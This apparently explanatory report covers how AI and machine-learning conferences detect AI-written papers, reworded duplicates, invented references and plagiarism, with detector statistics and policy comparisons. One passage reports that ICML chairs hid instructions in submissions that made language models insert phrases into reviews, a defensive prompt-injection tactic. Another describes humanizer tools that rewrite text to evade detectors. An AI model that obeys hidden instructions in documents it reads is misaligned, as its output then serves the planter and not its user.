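A position paper argues for a view about the field. In 2026, the chairs of one conference's position paper track required authors to write the final text substantially themselves and to use AI on it only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors could still use AI in the research behind a paper. They had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The conference's main track had a different policy.

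When the chairs ran Pangram, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%. This surprised them, because audits had found that its false alarm rate was below 0.1%, and it had flagged only 1% of papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. So they also ran it on papers from another NeurIPS track and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

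| Papers | Scored 100% | Scored 90% or more | Scored 50% or more | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| FAccT 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
| FAccT 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |

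The FAccT 2022 papers appeared before ChatGPT, so any high scores among them would have been false alarms. There were none, but a sample of 159 can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 18 of 969 human-written papers. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the steep rise in both NeurIPS tracks between 2025 and 2026. The comparison with FAccT 2025 is weaker, because those papers had been accepted, while the position papers included all submissions.

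The chairs worried that the detector could flag a 300-word window when a model had written only a small part of it. They tried windows of about 100 and 50 words on ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated. The average score was 100% with the standard windows, 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. They chose 100 words as a compromise, although three of the ten generated papers then scored below 90%. With this setting, the share of real submissions that scored at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

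They also tested whether Pangram would flag authors who had followed the rule. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to test twelve kinds of AI use:

- **Clearly permitted:** proofreading and light copy-editing.
- **Borderline:** heavy copy-editing, reorganising an argument, alternating human and AI edits, and translation.
- **Clearly forbidden:** expanding a one-sentence plan, changing the argument, writing a new passage, and writing a passage that a person then edits lightly.
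- **Diagnostic tests:** adding stock chatbot phrases to human text, and completing a passage after the chairs had cut between 5% and 95% of it.

Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permissible ones, even when the wording had changed substantially. It never flagged a passage in which the model had written 20% or less of the text.

Ten passages are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If Pangram wrongly flagged a tenth of all passages with a certain kind of edit, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of flagging none in a sample of ten. A high score for a whole paper is more reliable than a flag on a single passage, since it requires flags on most of the paper's windows. But Pangram could make the same mistake on every page if the author writes in an unusual style or uses the same editing tool throughout.

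### The rejections and the appeals

The chairs combined the scores with other evidence, such as what authors had declared about their use of AI.

| Decision | Score | Further condition | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Desk rejection | 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of which scored this high, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 |
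| Desk rejection | 50% or more | The authors said they hadn't used AI, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Request for evidence | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), normally with no right of appeal. Another 123 (12.7%) faced rejection unless their authors provided evidence by June 15. The limits were lenient in one respect, since about 300 other papers went ahead with at least half of their 100-word windows flagged.

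The condition about other rejected papers is harder to defend. Authors whose paper scored 85% would normally get a chance to explain, but they could lose that chance because one co-author had another paper rejected, even if the others had nothing to do with that paper.

To appeal, authors had to share an online version history and identify three versions of the paper. The first had to show that they had developed the substance before using AI, the second came just after the heaviest AI edits, and the third was the submission. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence.

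A version history is more useful than a detector score for investigating uncredited reuse. If the first draft contains the whole method, a model can't have introduced it during later editing. But the history won't show whether the author copied the method by hand or got it from a chatbot before starting to write. Relying on version histories also puts authors at a disadvantage if their software doesn't save old versions.

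NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published the outcome of the appeals. Its blog has ten posts from the August newsletter to the latest, *MLRC 2026* (2026), in late November, and none is about the appeals. The number of successful appeals would have given some indication of how often a score between 80% and 90% was misleading.

### Whether to judge authorship or quality

The chairs' main argument is that AI-generated text takes up reviewers' time. It is often polished but can depart from what the authors meant, and reviewers then have to find the discrepancies. A careful author might check every line and use the model only to rephrase their own ideas. But a reader can't distinguish that author from a careless one, and the chairs don't think the research community should have to try. They would prefer that authors who rely heavily on AI keep records.

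They also argue that even when an AI-generated paper makes sense, it may be unclear who deserves credit for it. Their argument about reviewers' time supports a rule on who writes the text, which a detector can help enforce. But a detector can't determine who deserves credit, because its score contains no information about where the ideas came from.

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports on the debate that followed when an author complained on Reddit about a rejection. Critics objected to false alarms, the use of a closed-source program and circular reasoning. The circularity is a real difficulty because the high scores in 2026 are evidence of widespread AI use only if Pangram is accurate on those papers, and nobody has an independent record of which authors used AI. The FAccT 2022 papers are a partial answer, but people's writing may have changed since, perhaps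 because they now read so much AI-generated text.

Editors could instead ignore whether AI wrote a paper and reject weak papers for being weak, as Munger (2026) proposes in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*. Within two months, Munger, who edits a journal, received three papers to review that seemed substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. When Munger raised this, the journals' editors declined to act.

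Judging papers on quality avoids accusing anyone of using AI because of a detector score. But reviewers would still have to read all the papers that the NeurIPS chairs wanted to spare them. It also wouldn't stop good work taken from someone else, such as the "resonance graph" proposal, whose source the first reviewers missed.

### Polished abstracts and disguised ones

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors treat different amounts of AI help. The researchers collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 were from 2013–2015, before ChatGPT, and 336 from 2023–2025.

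Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produced three versions of each abstract: one by polishing the abstract alone, one by polishing it with the full paper as context, and one by writing a new abstract from the paper. The researchers ran Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on every version and counted a score of at least 0.5 as a flag.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
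|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the full paper | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the paper | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, after disguise | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Pangram flagged nearly all the newly written abstracts, although they described the authors' own research. It also flagged most of the polished ones. This seems to conflict with the NeurIPS test, in which it flagged none of the permissible edits.

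The instructions probably explain much of the difference. For proofreading and light copy-editing, the NeurIPS chairs limited the model to small corrections. Karr and colleagues told Gemini to rewrite the abstract "to sound better and more human-like", which allows much larger changes. The two tests also used different language models and versions of Pangram. The different cut-offs matter less, since raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changed Pangram's results in the abstract study. Asking a chatbot to "improve" a paragraph may therefore be more likely to trigger a flag than asking it to fix the grammar.

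Some flags on recent originals may be correct, because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent abstracts in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Karr and colleagues point out that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but word choice alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Pangram flagged none of the theology abstracts from 2013–2015. Theologians may have used AI for their prose more than chemists did.

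The researchers also ran the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a *humanizer*, or program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Both detectors then missed at least 96% of them, as the last row of the table shows. The researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts still had the right scientific meaning, so some might not have been fit to submit.

A plagiarist who has a model reword a paper can easily add this step, but an honest author who used one to polish an abstract may see no need to. Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. They recommend considering drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work.

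### Telling human ideas from AI ideas

Detecting the origin of an idea, and not just of its wording, might seem more relevant to plagiarism. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) tested whether this is possible. The study used 846 computer science papers from 2017 to 2021, whose ideas must have come from people. Language models extracted the research problem from each paper and proposed their own solutions.

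Models then summarised both the human and the AI solutions, and reworded the summaries in four further stages. Some versions were technical, some brief, and some for readers with no expertise. Since models had written all the summaries, a classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising AI prose.

The researchers trained eight kinds of classifier to separate the two groups. The table gives the F1 scores of three of them at each stage. Guessing would score about 50.

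| Classifier | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird, given the research problem too | 92.3 | 83.4 | 70.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 62.7 |
| T5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 59.0 | 54.4 | 49.9 |

Across all the classifiers and two training methods, the average fall was 25.4 points. The versions for non-experts were the hardest to classify. In the first stage, words such as "adaptive", "hybrid" and "dynamically" were strong signs of an AI idea, so the classifiers seem to have relied on vocabulary that later rewording removed. Shahriar and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write differently.

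Even a classifier that could perfectly tell whether an idea came from a human or a language model would be a bad plagiarism test. When a model restates a published method, the idea still comes from the people who wrote the original paper, so the classifier would correctly label it as human and miss the plagiarism.

### Percentage limits at Chinese journals

Many Chinese journals and universities set a maximum percentage of AI-generated text, which they measure with detectors from academic databases such as CNKI. The Paper, a Chinese news site, compared their rules in November 2026:

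| Institution | Limit | If a paper exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| A journal of applied law | 10% overall, 20% in any part | No review |
| Jilin Normal University's journal | 15% | Rejection |
| *Ecological Economy* | 30% | Rejection, with no resubmission after lowering the score |
| Sichuan University, final-year theses | 20% in the humanities, 15% in science, engineering and medicine | Not stated |
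| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2026 graduates | 40% | The thesis fails the check |

A paper with a detector score of 18% could therefore go to review at one journal and be rejected at another. The scores may not even be comparable, because institutions use different detectors and developers update them. Some employers also run new detectors on candidates' old publications, so researchers can come under suspicion for papers that journals accepted years ago.

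A researcher in traditional Chinese medicine, whom the news site The Paper calls Ma, had a paper with a text-matching score of only 0.5%. After CNKI updated its detector, the paper's AI score rose to 35%. The journal required a score below 20% and wouldn't accept a signed statement that Ma had written the text without AI. Ma asked CNKI for a manual review but had received no reply after more than ten days. A friend's paper, which Ma said was written entirely without AI, scored 100%. In an earlier test by the news site, a fully AI-generated paper had scored 99.9%.

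These accounts come from the authors, and nobody has confirmed how they wrote their papers. But the limits do give authors a reason to write worse. Ma rewrote another paper until its score was low enough, and said the result read like a second-grader's composition. The journal sent it back because its language was too colloquial.

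## What conference rules forbid and what has led to desk rejection

The large AI conferences forbid plagiarism, near-identical submissions and invented references. Some also require authors to disclose their use of AI, and most now limit how many papers one author can submit. Since late 2025 they have rejected hundreds of papers under these rules. But none of the venues discussed here appears to have published a count of papers rejected for plagiarism, and few say they compare submissions with other papers.

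### Rules against plagiarism

The ICML 2026 call for papers includes the rule "Plagiarism in any form is forbidden." Authors are also responsible for anything an AI tool writes for them that could count as plagiarism. Under the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, the chairs can respond to plagiarism by rejecting every paper the authors have under consideration, informing their universities and sharing their names with other conferences.

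CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, defines plagiarism as "appropriating the words or results of another, without credit". The definition doesn't mention methods or ideas, so it doesn't clearly cover the imagined speech-recognition paper, which took a method but reported its own results in its own words. This gap may not matter in practice, because CVPR refers suspected cases to IEEE, whose definition includes ideas and processes. CVPR also warns authors that "an LLM did it" is no defence.

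The most detailed rules on AI-assisted reuse come from ACL Rolling Review, a service that reviews papers for the main conferences on language processing. If a model generates text about existing ideas and copies some of the wording from elsewhere, the authors must cite the sources of both the text and the ideas. If a model proposes something that seems new, they must search the literature for earlier work. They must also check their text and code for plagiarism.

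At the other extreme, the *Desk Rejection* page for ICAPS 2025, a conference on automated planning, lists plagiarism first among the grounds for rejection but describes it only as impersonating an existing paper's authors. A chair could confirm such impersonation in minutes, but the rule wouldn't cover any of the reworded papers discussed so far.

Several venues also excuse authors for not citing very recent work. ICML does so for papers made public less than two months before its deadline, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't require detailed comparisons with papers less than three months old. These rules protect researchers who reach the same result independently, but they also make a missing citation to a recent preprint weak evidence of plagiarism. NeurIPS limits this exception by requiring authors to cite any paper that influenced their submission, however recent, though an author who got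 a method from a language model may not know which paper it came from.

CVPR's organisers say they are "actively checking for plagiarism" without describing how. They also say the software that assigns submissions to reviewers by expertise is accurate enough that plagiarized papers regularly go to the people they were taken from, but they give no figures. This safeguard doesn't depend on matching words, so it would presumably catch some reworded papers too, but only if the source's author is reviewing for the conference and receives that paper.

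### Near-identical submissions

Rules on duplicate submission are more specific than rules on plagiarism. CVPR forbids submitting a paper that overlaps by 20% or more with the authors' other work, but doesn't say how to measure the overlap. A thoroughly reworded duplicate could score near zero if overlap is measured by shared words and near 100% if it is measured by content. ACL Rolling Review avoids this problem by limiting text and contributions separately. At most 10% of a paper's text can come from other publications, and its stated contributions can't overlap with theirs at all.

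ICML's chairs were concerned about authors who submit many small variations on one theme, which the chairs call "thinly sliced contributions". Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that papers with a shared author must cite and discuss each other if their topics are related. If they don't, the chairs can reject every paper by any of the authors, even if some are senior researchers who didn't know about the violation.

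A requirement to cite related papers is much easier to enforce than a ban on similar ones. Chairs still have to decide whether two topics are related, but not how much of one paper repeats the other. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, they can reject a paper for a missing citation even if it differs substantively from the paper it should have cited. ACL Rolling Review has adopted the same requirement.

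AAAI, a conference covering all of AI, explicitly forbids reworded copies. Its rules for 2027 ban "obfuscated duplicates or 'alternative universe' versions of substantially the same work", as well as papers with only cosmetic changes.

| Venue | Rule on similar papers by the same authors | Similarity check on submissions |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | No "substantially similar" papers | None stated |
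| ICML 2026 | Related papers must cite and discuss each other | None stated |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Chairs may reject both papers if publishing one would leave the other with too little new | Extra scrutiny of papers very similar to recent work |
| CVPR 2026 | Less than 20% overlap | "Actively checking", method not stated |
| AAAI-27 | No reworded duplicates | Described in detail for AAAI-26 |
| ACL Rolling Review | At most 10% reused text and no shared contributions | None stated, but authors must check their own work |

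A venue may run checks that its rules don't mention. For example, NeurIPS staff compared their 2025 submissions with AAAI's, and ICLR and ACL Rolling Review allowed a similar comparison.

### How AAAI found 141 duplicates

The organisers of AAAI-26 have published the closest thing to a count of rejections for reworded work. Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions*, report that they rejected 141 papers because the authors had submitted the same or very similar work elsewhere, or twice to AAAI. They describe four kinds of overlap:

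- **Exact duplicates** are identical papers.
- **Obfuscated duplicates** present the same solution to the same problem in different words. They often report identical results for algorithms with different names.
- **"Alternative universe" papers** offer slightly different solutions and test them on the same data, but the later paper doesn't compare its method with the earlier one. Both may claim to be the best.
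- **"Salami" slices** describe closely related parts of one system, often with a lot of shared text.

An obfuscated duplicate resembles the "resonance graph" proposal, except that the authors have disguised their own work. Identical results are a useful clue, as the unchanged numbers were in the disguised version of LongRecipe.

The organisers compared AAAI submissions with each other and with those at nine other venues. They started with NeurIPS, whose staff had measured the *edit distance* between titles and abstracts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. This found 46 genuine exact duplicates and nine very similar pairs, of which the organisers rejected eight. They then ranked the pairs by the similarity of their embeddings and examined the top 100, which led to nine more rejections. The numbers are small, but comparing meanings through embeddings found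 duplicates that comparing wording had missed.

For the other venues, and for pairs within AAAI, the process had three steps:

1. OpenReview, the platform that manages submissions for all six venues in the table above, compared titles and abstracts using embeddings. It kept the 400 closest matches for each paper, then discarded any pair without a shared author.
2. GPT-5 read the full text of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 and rated their overlap from 0 to 5.
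3. Three people read each pair rated 5, and some of those rated 4. The organisers rejected a paper only if all three agreed that it broke the rules.

The table includes the comparison with NeurIPS.

| Stage | AAAI and other venues | Within AAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a shared author | 98,846 | 17,170 |
| Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 | 11,475 | 6,061 |
| Pairs reviewed by people | 64 | 27 |
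| AAAI papers rejected | 105 | 36 |

Rejections outnumber reviewed pairs partly because exact duplicates didn't need a full reading. About a third of the 141 rejected papers were exact duplicates of NeurIPS papers, so fewer than 100 could have been reworded.

Wagstaff and colleagues think the true number of duplicates is much higher, probably in the thousands. They may be right, since people reviewed only about one in 190 of the pairs above the similarity threshold. But the reviewed pairs were mostly those GPT-5 rated worst, so their high rejection rate can't be applied to the rest. The organisers call the 0.9 threshold arbitrary, and nobody has yet tested GPT-5's ratings against human judgment.

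The embeddings may also have produced many innocent matches. OpenReview averaged the scores of SPECTER2 and SciNCL, two models trained using citations between papers. Results from Liu, Yang and colleagues suggested that such training favours related work over restated ideas, and two honest papers from one laboratory are often closely related.

The main search covered only pairs of papers with a shared author, so the 141 rejections do not measure how common plagiarism was. The total includes some duplicates with no shared author, which could be plagiarism or one team using two sets of names. The organisers also compared only papers under review at the same time, which would miss copying from published work.

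Without the shared-author condition, the comparison within AAAI alone would start with about nine million matches (400 for each of the 22,423 papers under review) instead of 17,170 pairs. A stricter similarity threshold would reduce that number but also exclude more of the thoroughly reworded copies.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Venues differ on how much AI use authors should disclose. CVPR lets authors use any tools they find productive. ICML encourages them to explain notable uses in their research methods. The NeurIPS main track requires an explanation only if AI is an important or unusual part of the method, not if it just helped with editing. ACL Rolling Review asks about AI use on a compulsory checklist but exempts simple proofreading.

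For 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model. Its current policy, *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, requires authors to disclose that a model proposed a hypothesis, helped to design an experiment or supplied part of a proof, but only recommends disclosing that it drafted sections of the paper or helped to find a topic.

This division helps trace uncredited reuse better than a rule about who wrote the sentences would. A model that proposes a hypothesis may be restating someone else's, and a reviewer who knows the hypothesis came from a model can search for an earlier source. In ICLR's sample statement, the authors say they checked AI-generated ideas for plagiarism with "a manual literature survey". But if a model suggests the topic and the authors develop it themselves, they may not have to mention the model.

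Disclosure rules also depend on authors being honest. A plagiarist who has a model reword someone else's paper is unlikely to admit it, and nothing in the finished paper reliably shows that a model suggested the idea.

### What ICLR enforced in 2026

ICLR holds authors responsible for any plagiarism or falsehood that an AI model introduces. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, it explained how it would enforce this rule. The organisers would run AI-text detectors and pass suspicious papers to the area chairs. Because detectors can be wrong, the organisers would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found "concrete evidence" of a problem, such as false claims or invented references.

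The announcement also said that papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use would be rejected, but the requirement for concrete evidence meant that a high detector score was not enough. Honest authors who had used a model heavily without disclosing it and careful plagiarists were therefore both fairly safe if their papers contained no obvious errors.

In the same post, the organisers warned about authors who had submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, "LLM-paraphrased or otherwise", without citing the others. The organisers said they were defining "severe consequences" and would publish the policy and process later.

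ICLR does not appear to have specifically addressed reworded versions of the same paper. Its retrospective on the 2026 review doesn't mention them, and its 2027 guidelines contain only a general ban on identical or substantially similar submissions. AAAI's organisers rejected 18 papers that overlapped with ICLR submissions and notified ICLR of each one. Whether ICLR rejected its own versions of those papers is not public.

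The retrospective does describe a large check for invented references. ICLR used software that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The software made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal.

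According to the retrospective, ICLR's organisers enforced their AI rules on submissions largely by looking for references that didn't exist. In all, they desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions, or 4%. The organisers say the reference check partly explains why this rate was higher than in earlier years, but they don't break the total down by cause, so it can't be used as a count of papers rejected for invented references, let alone for plagiarism.

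### Invented references at other conferences

In 2026, ACL, the leading conference on language processing, found non-existent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted. The chairs ran an automated check on the final versions, and experts confirmed that the references didn't exist. The chairs withdrew their acceptance of all of these papers, although they knew some authors might already have made travel plans.

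The chairs stated that an invented reference breaks the rules "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". They therefore only had to show that the cited work didn't exist, not that anyone had used AI or meant to deceive.

Penalties for unverifiable references differ greatly between conferences. ACL later required the affected papers to go through its normal resubmission process, so the authors lost their place at the conference but could try again. EMNLP, another conference on language processing, has threatened a harsher penalty. GPTZero, which is checking every reference submitted to EMNLP 2026, says one unverifiable reference could make all of a paper's authors ineligible for that year's conference and the next.

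A year earlier, EMNLP 2025 had accepted more than 100 such papers, according to *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026). An independent analysis, described in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), found at least 53 among the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The same article takes a statement from the NeurIPS board as a sign that the conference's leaders were unsure what to do about these papers.

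An invented reference is a sign of carelessness, and careless authors may well miss uncredited reuse in text that a model wrote for them. But the check covers only the references a paper includes, and uncredited reuse involves a source it omits. The imagined hospital team, which used another paper's method without citing it, could therefore pass the check, while an author who did original work but let a model format the bibliography could lose an accepted paper.

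### Limits on the number of papers

Authors who submit many variants of one paper are more likely to get at least one accepted. Several venues now limit how many papers each author can submit. CVPR's limit is 25 and AAAI's is 10. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has allowed 20 papers per author, including at most five as first author. It also guarantees a review only to papers whose authors provide a qualified reviewer or chair, and chooses among the rest by lottery.

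New ICLR rules for 2027 let each author submit at most 20 papers, only one of which can lack an author qualified to review. To qualify, a person needs at least one accepted paper at a major venue in AI, computer vision, language processing or robotics. If anyone exceeds either limit, the organisers reject papers at random until everyone is within it.

The organisers chose a cautious limit of 20 papers per author. They say they find it difficult to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many, but they were reluctant to set a lower limit at short notice because junior researchers can't always control how many papers the head of their group puts their name on. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 in 2026, so the limit will directly affect very few people.

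The one-paper limit will affect more people. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of these had an author with more than one such paper. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the group and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. (These rounded figures imply nearly 1,000 desk rejections in this group alone, more than the 779 in the retrospective. The two posts must count differently, perhaps because the retrospective includes only correctly formatted papers.)

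ICLR acknowledges that the rule has several drawbacks. Some of the newcomers' papers were excellent, and a junior researcher may have a backlog of good papers because earlier reviews were poor. Established scientists from other fields may not qualify as reviewers either. The rule also gives newcomers a reason to offer authorship to a qualified researcher who did none of the work. ICLR asks people to report such offers.

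arXiv, the preprint repository, introduced a stricter limit in October 2026, of two papers a month for each submitter. A limit like this is likely to delay some honest researchers who finish several papers at once.

Limits on submissions per author can reduce the number of variants that one author submits to one conference. They are less effective against variants spread across several conferences, since an author can submit up to the limit at each. They do almost nothing to prevent plagiarism of other people's work, because a plagiarist needs to submit only one paper.

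### What the large rejections had in common

Conferences seem to reject papers in large numbers only when the violation is easy to verify. The reference checks at ICLR and ACL fit this pattern because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and so do the exact duplicates at AAAI. The 497 papers that ICML rejected in 2026 also fit it, although that case concerned AI use in reviewing rather than in the papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the chairs hid instructions in each submission that made language models insert particular phrases into a review.

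Identifying reworded duplicates at AAAI required judgment. Three people had to read both papers and agree that they overlapped too much. This was the slowest part of the process, and the organisers ran out of time to check more pairs.

The clear exception is the NeurIPS position paper track, where NeurIPS rejected 178 papers largely because of a detector's scores. Nobody could confirm a score by examining the paper, but a program could score every submission with little effort. How easily a conference can find suspicious papers and decide on them therefore explains the large-scale rejections better than how well it can verify the violation.

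Establishing plagiarism by rewording takes a lot of work at the scale of a large conference. If a program picked one possible source for each of ICLR's 19,525 submissions, and three people compared each pair, as at AAAI, that would take about 58,600 readings. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews in the whole 2026 process, so the comparisons would add more than three-quarters as many readings again. A good program could reduce the work by passing on only the strongest matches, but tests of existing programs suggest that it would then miss some copies and flag some honest papers.

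This may be one reason why none of these venues has published a figure for plagiarism. Another may be that they handle such cases privately. The earlier ACM figures count claims rather than confirmed cases, and combine plagiarism with other authorship violations. The rules do seem to be used, at least at CVPR, whose organisers write about plagiarism cases as a regular occurrence. ICML already collects the names of people it finds to have broken its ethics rules, so it could probably publish yearly totals for each type of violation without identifying anyone.

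## How a suspected case is proved and decided

Suppose a program checks every conference submission and flags the imagined speech-recognition paper as a likely copy of the image-recognition paper. Before the chairs can call this plagiarism, someone has to show that the speech paper's authors took the method from the image paper without crediting it.

### Why a flag is only a starting point

If few submissions are copies, even an accurate check can be wrong about most of the papers it flags. If 1% of the papers at a conference with 20,000 submissions, about as many as ICLR received in 2026, copy earlier work, then 200 are copies and 19,800 are honest. A check that performs as well as ClaimNov did for Liu and colleagues, catching 97% of copies and wrongly flagging 1.5% of honest papers, would flag 194 copies and 297 honest papers.

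| | Submissions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 200 | 194 |
| Honest | 19,800 | 297 |
| Total | 20,000 | 491 |

Only 194 of the 491 flags, about 40%, are correct. Honest papers outnumber copies 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than the copies do.

The 1% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of submissions are copies. About 77% of the flags would be right if the share were 5%, and about 11% if it were 0.2%. The other two rates come from a small test on short research proposals, and a check of full papers against the whole literature would probably do worse.

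### Finding the source and checking the dates

A complaint from a person usually contains more information than a program's flag. ACM requires complainants to identify themselves, cite both papers and point to the specific pages or paragraphs that support the claim. It doesn't investigate unsupported allegations. Under its operations manual, IEEE (2024) also accepts complaints about unpublished ideas, and asks for the names of the people who had the idea and a verifiable date.

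The chairs then need to know which paper came first. They should look for the earliest public version of the image paper, since a preprint may have appeared long before the published article. They should also look for an even older paper with the same method, because both teams may have taken the method from it.

Dates can also test the authors' explanation. If they say that a language model suggested the method from memory, this is possible only if the image paper appeared before the model's training data ended. A model that can search the web could have found the paper even if it appeared after that date.

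The time between the two papers also matters under *concurrent-work rules*, which excuse authors from comparing their paper with work that appeared within a set period before the deadline. Suppose the image paper appeared ten weeks before the deadline. The speech paper's authors would have to discuss it at ICML, where the period is two months, but wouldn't have to compare the two in detail at ACL Rolling Review, where the period is three months.

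ICML treats papers released in the last few weeks before submission as independent research, but it still requires authors to cite any work they used. Authors may therefore omit a comparison with a new preprint, but they may not take its method without citing it. To show that they used such a recent paper, an investigator would need strong evidence, like a record of their model retrieving it.

### Matching the method part by part

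The next step is to list each component of the suspect paper's method beside its counterpart in the source. Suppose the speech and image papers also share two odd details. Both train their final model for exactly 37 passes through the data, and both have an equation that mistakenly counts some discarded items twice.

| Image paper | Speech paper | Value as evidence of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Trains two networks on different halves of the data | Trains two recognisers on separate recordings | Weak, because many methods compare two models |
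| Deletes images on which the networks disagree | Discards clips that the recognisers transcribe differently | Moderate, because others could think of it |
| Trains a third network on the rest | Trains a third recogniser on the rest | Weak, because it follows from the previous step |
| Uses 37 passes | Uses 37 passes | Strong, unless there is a common reason for the number |
| Counts some deleted images twice | Counts some discarded clips twice | Very strong, especially if the mistake is unusual |

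Two teams can easily reach the same good solution independently because it works, so a shared mistake or arbitrary choice is stronger evidence of copying. Matching notation can suggest copying for the same reason, as it did when two First Proof solutions reused Schwartz's labels.

Shared details can have innocent explanations. For example, both teams might have used the same public code, which sets the number of passes to 37 and contains the error. An investigator should check popular code and earlier papers before treating a detail as distinctive.

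An odd detail that appears in both papers can greatly strengthen the case for copying. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 194 correctly flagged papers share such a detail with their source, while only 1% of the 297 wrongly flagged papers share one with the paper they supposedly copied. About 97 copies and three honest papers would then have a shared detail, so 97% of the flagged papers with one would be real copies. The other 97 copies would have none, so the absence of a shared detail wouldn't clear a paper. The calculation assumes that the program hadn't already used the detail to flag the paper.

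An investigator should record the differences as well as the matches, because a paper can share one step with an earlier method and differ in all the steps that matter. Zhang and colleagues' OpenNovelty explains technical differences only when it finds no overlap.

Finally, the investigator checks the citations. If the speech paper cites the image paper where it introduces the filtering method, the authors have credited the method's source, though they may still have exaggerated their own contribution. If it cites the image paper only as an example of research on images, they have not credited the source of the method.

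### When the earlier paper may be the authors' own

A suspect paper may restate its own authors' earlier work. Reviewers can't check this in *double-blind review*, where authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, so the program chairs have to compare the two papers' author lists.

If the author lists are the same, the problem is duplication. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, sets out a separate procedure for duplication in *Plagiarism in a submitted manuscript* (2006). The penalties can still be serious. In one example ACM has published, the authors sent nearly identical papers to a conference and a journal at the same time. The conference rejected its version, and ACM barred the authors from its publications for a year.

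Cases are harder to judge when the two papers share only some of their authors. IEEE counts it as plagiarism if authors reuse a paper they wrote with other people and don't cite it, since those people lose credit. ACM gives an example of a former adviser who published a paper on a student's thesis work without naming the student as an author. The adviser had tried to contact the student, but ACM considered the attempt insufficient and retracted the paper.

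The order of two papers may also be unclear if the authors submitted both to the same conference. ICML avoids this problem by treating each author's other submissions as prior work, as Agarwal and colleagues explain.

Anonymity also limits whom the chairs can consult. Gupta and Pruthi asked source authors to confirm suspected copying, but doing this at a conference could reveal a confidential submission to a competitor. The risk is smaller at ICLR, which posts submissions publicly. Telling a reviewer that a match is "only duplication" would also reveal who wrote the paper.

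### Hearing the authors

COPE advises editors who find clear plagiarism to write to the corresponding author and enclose the evidence. If that author doesn't reply, the editor should try the other authors and then their institution, and keep contacting the institution every three to six months. COPE considers an explanation satisfactory if, for example, the author made an honest mistake, the journal's instructions were unclear or the author is very junior. Even then, the editor may require a revision or reject the paper.

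At IEEE, the editor appoints an independent committee of experts in the topic. Unlike COPE, IEEE lets the committee contact the authors' institution only if the committee knows that the institution has already investigated. ACM gives the accused authors as much of the evidence as it can without naming the complainant. If they admit the violation and waive their right to appeal, ACM proceeds directly to a penalty.

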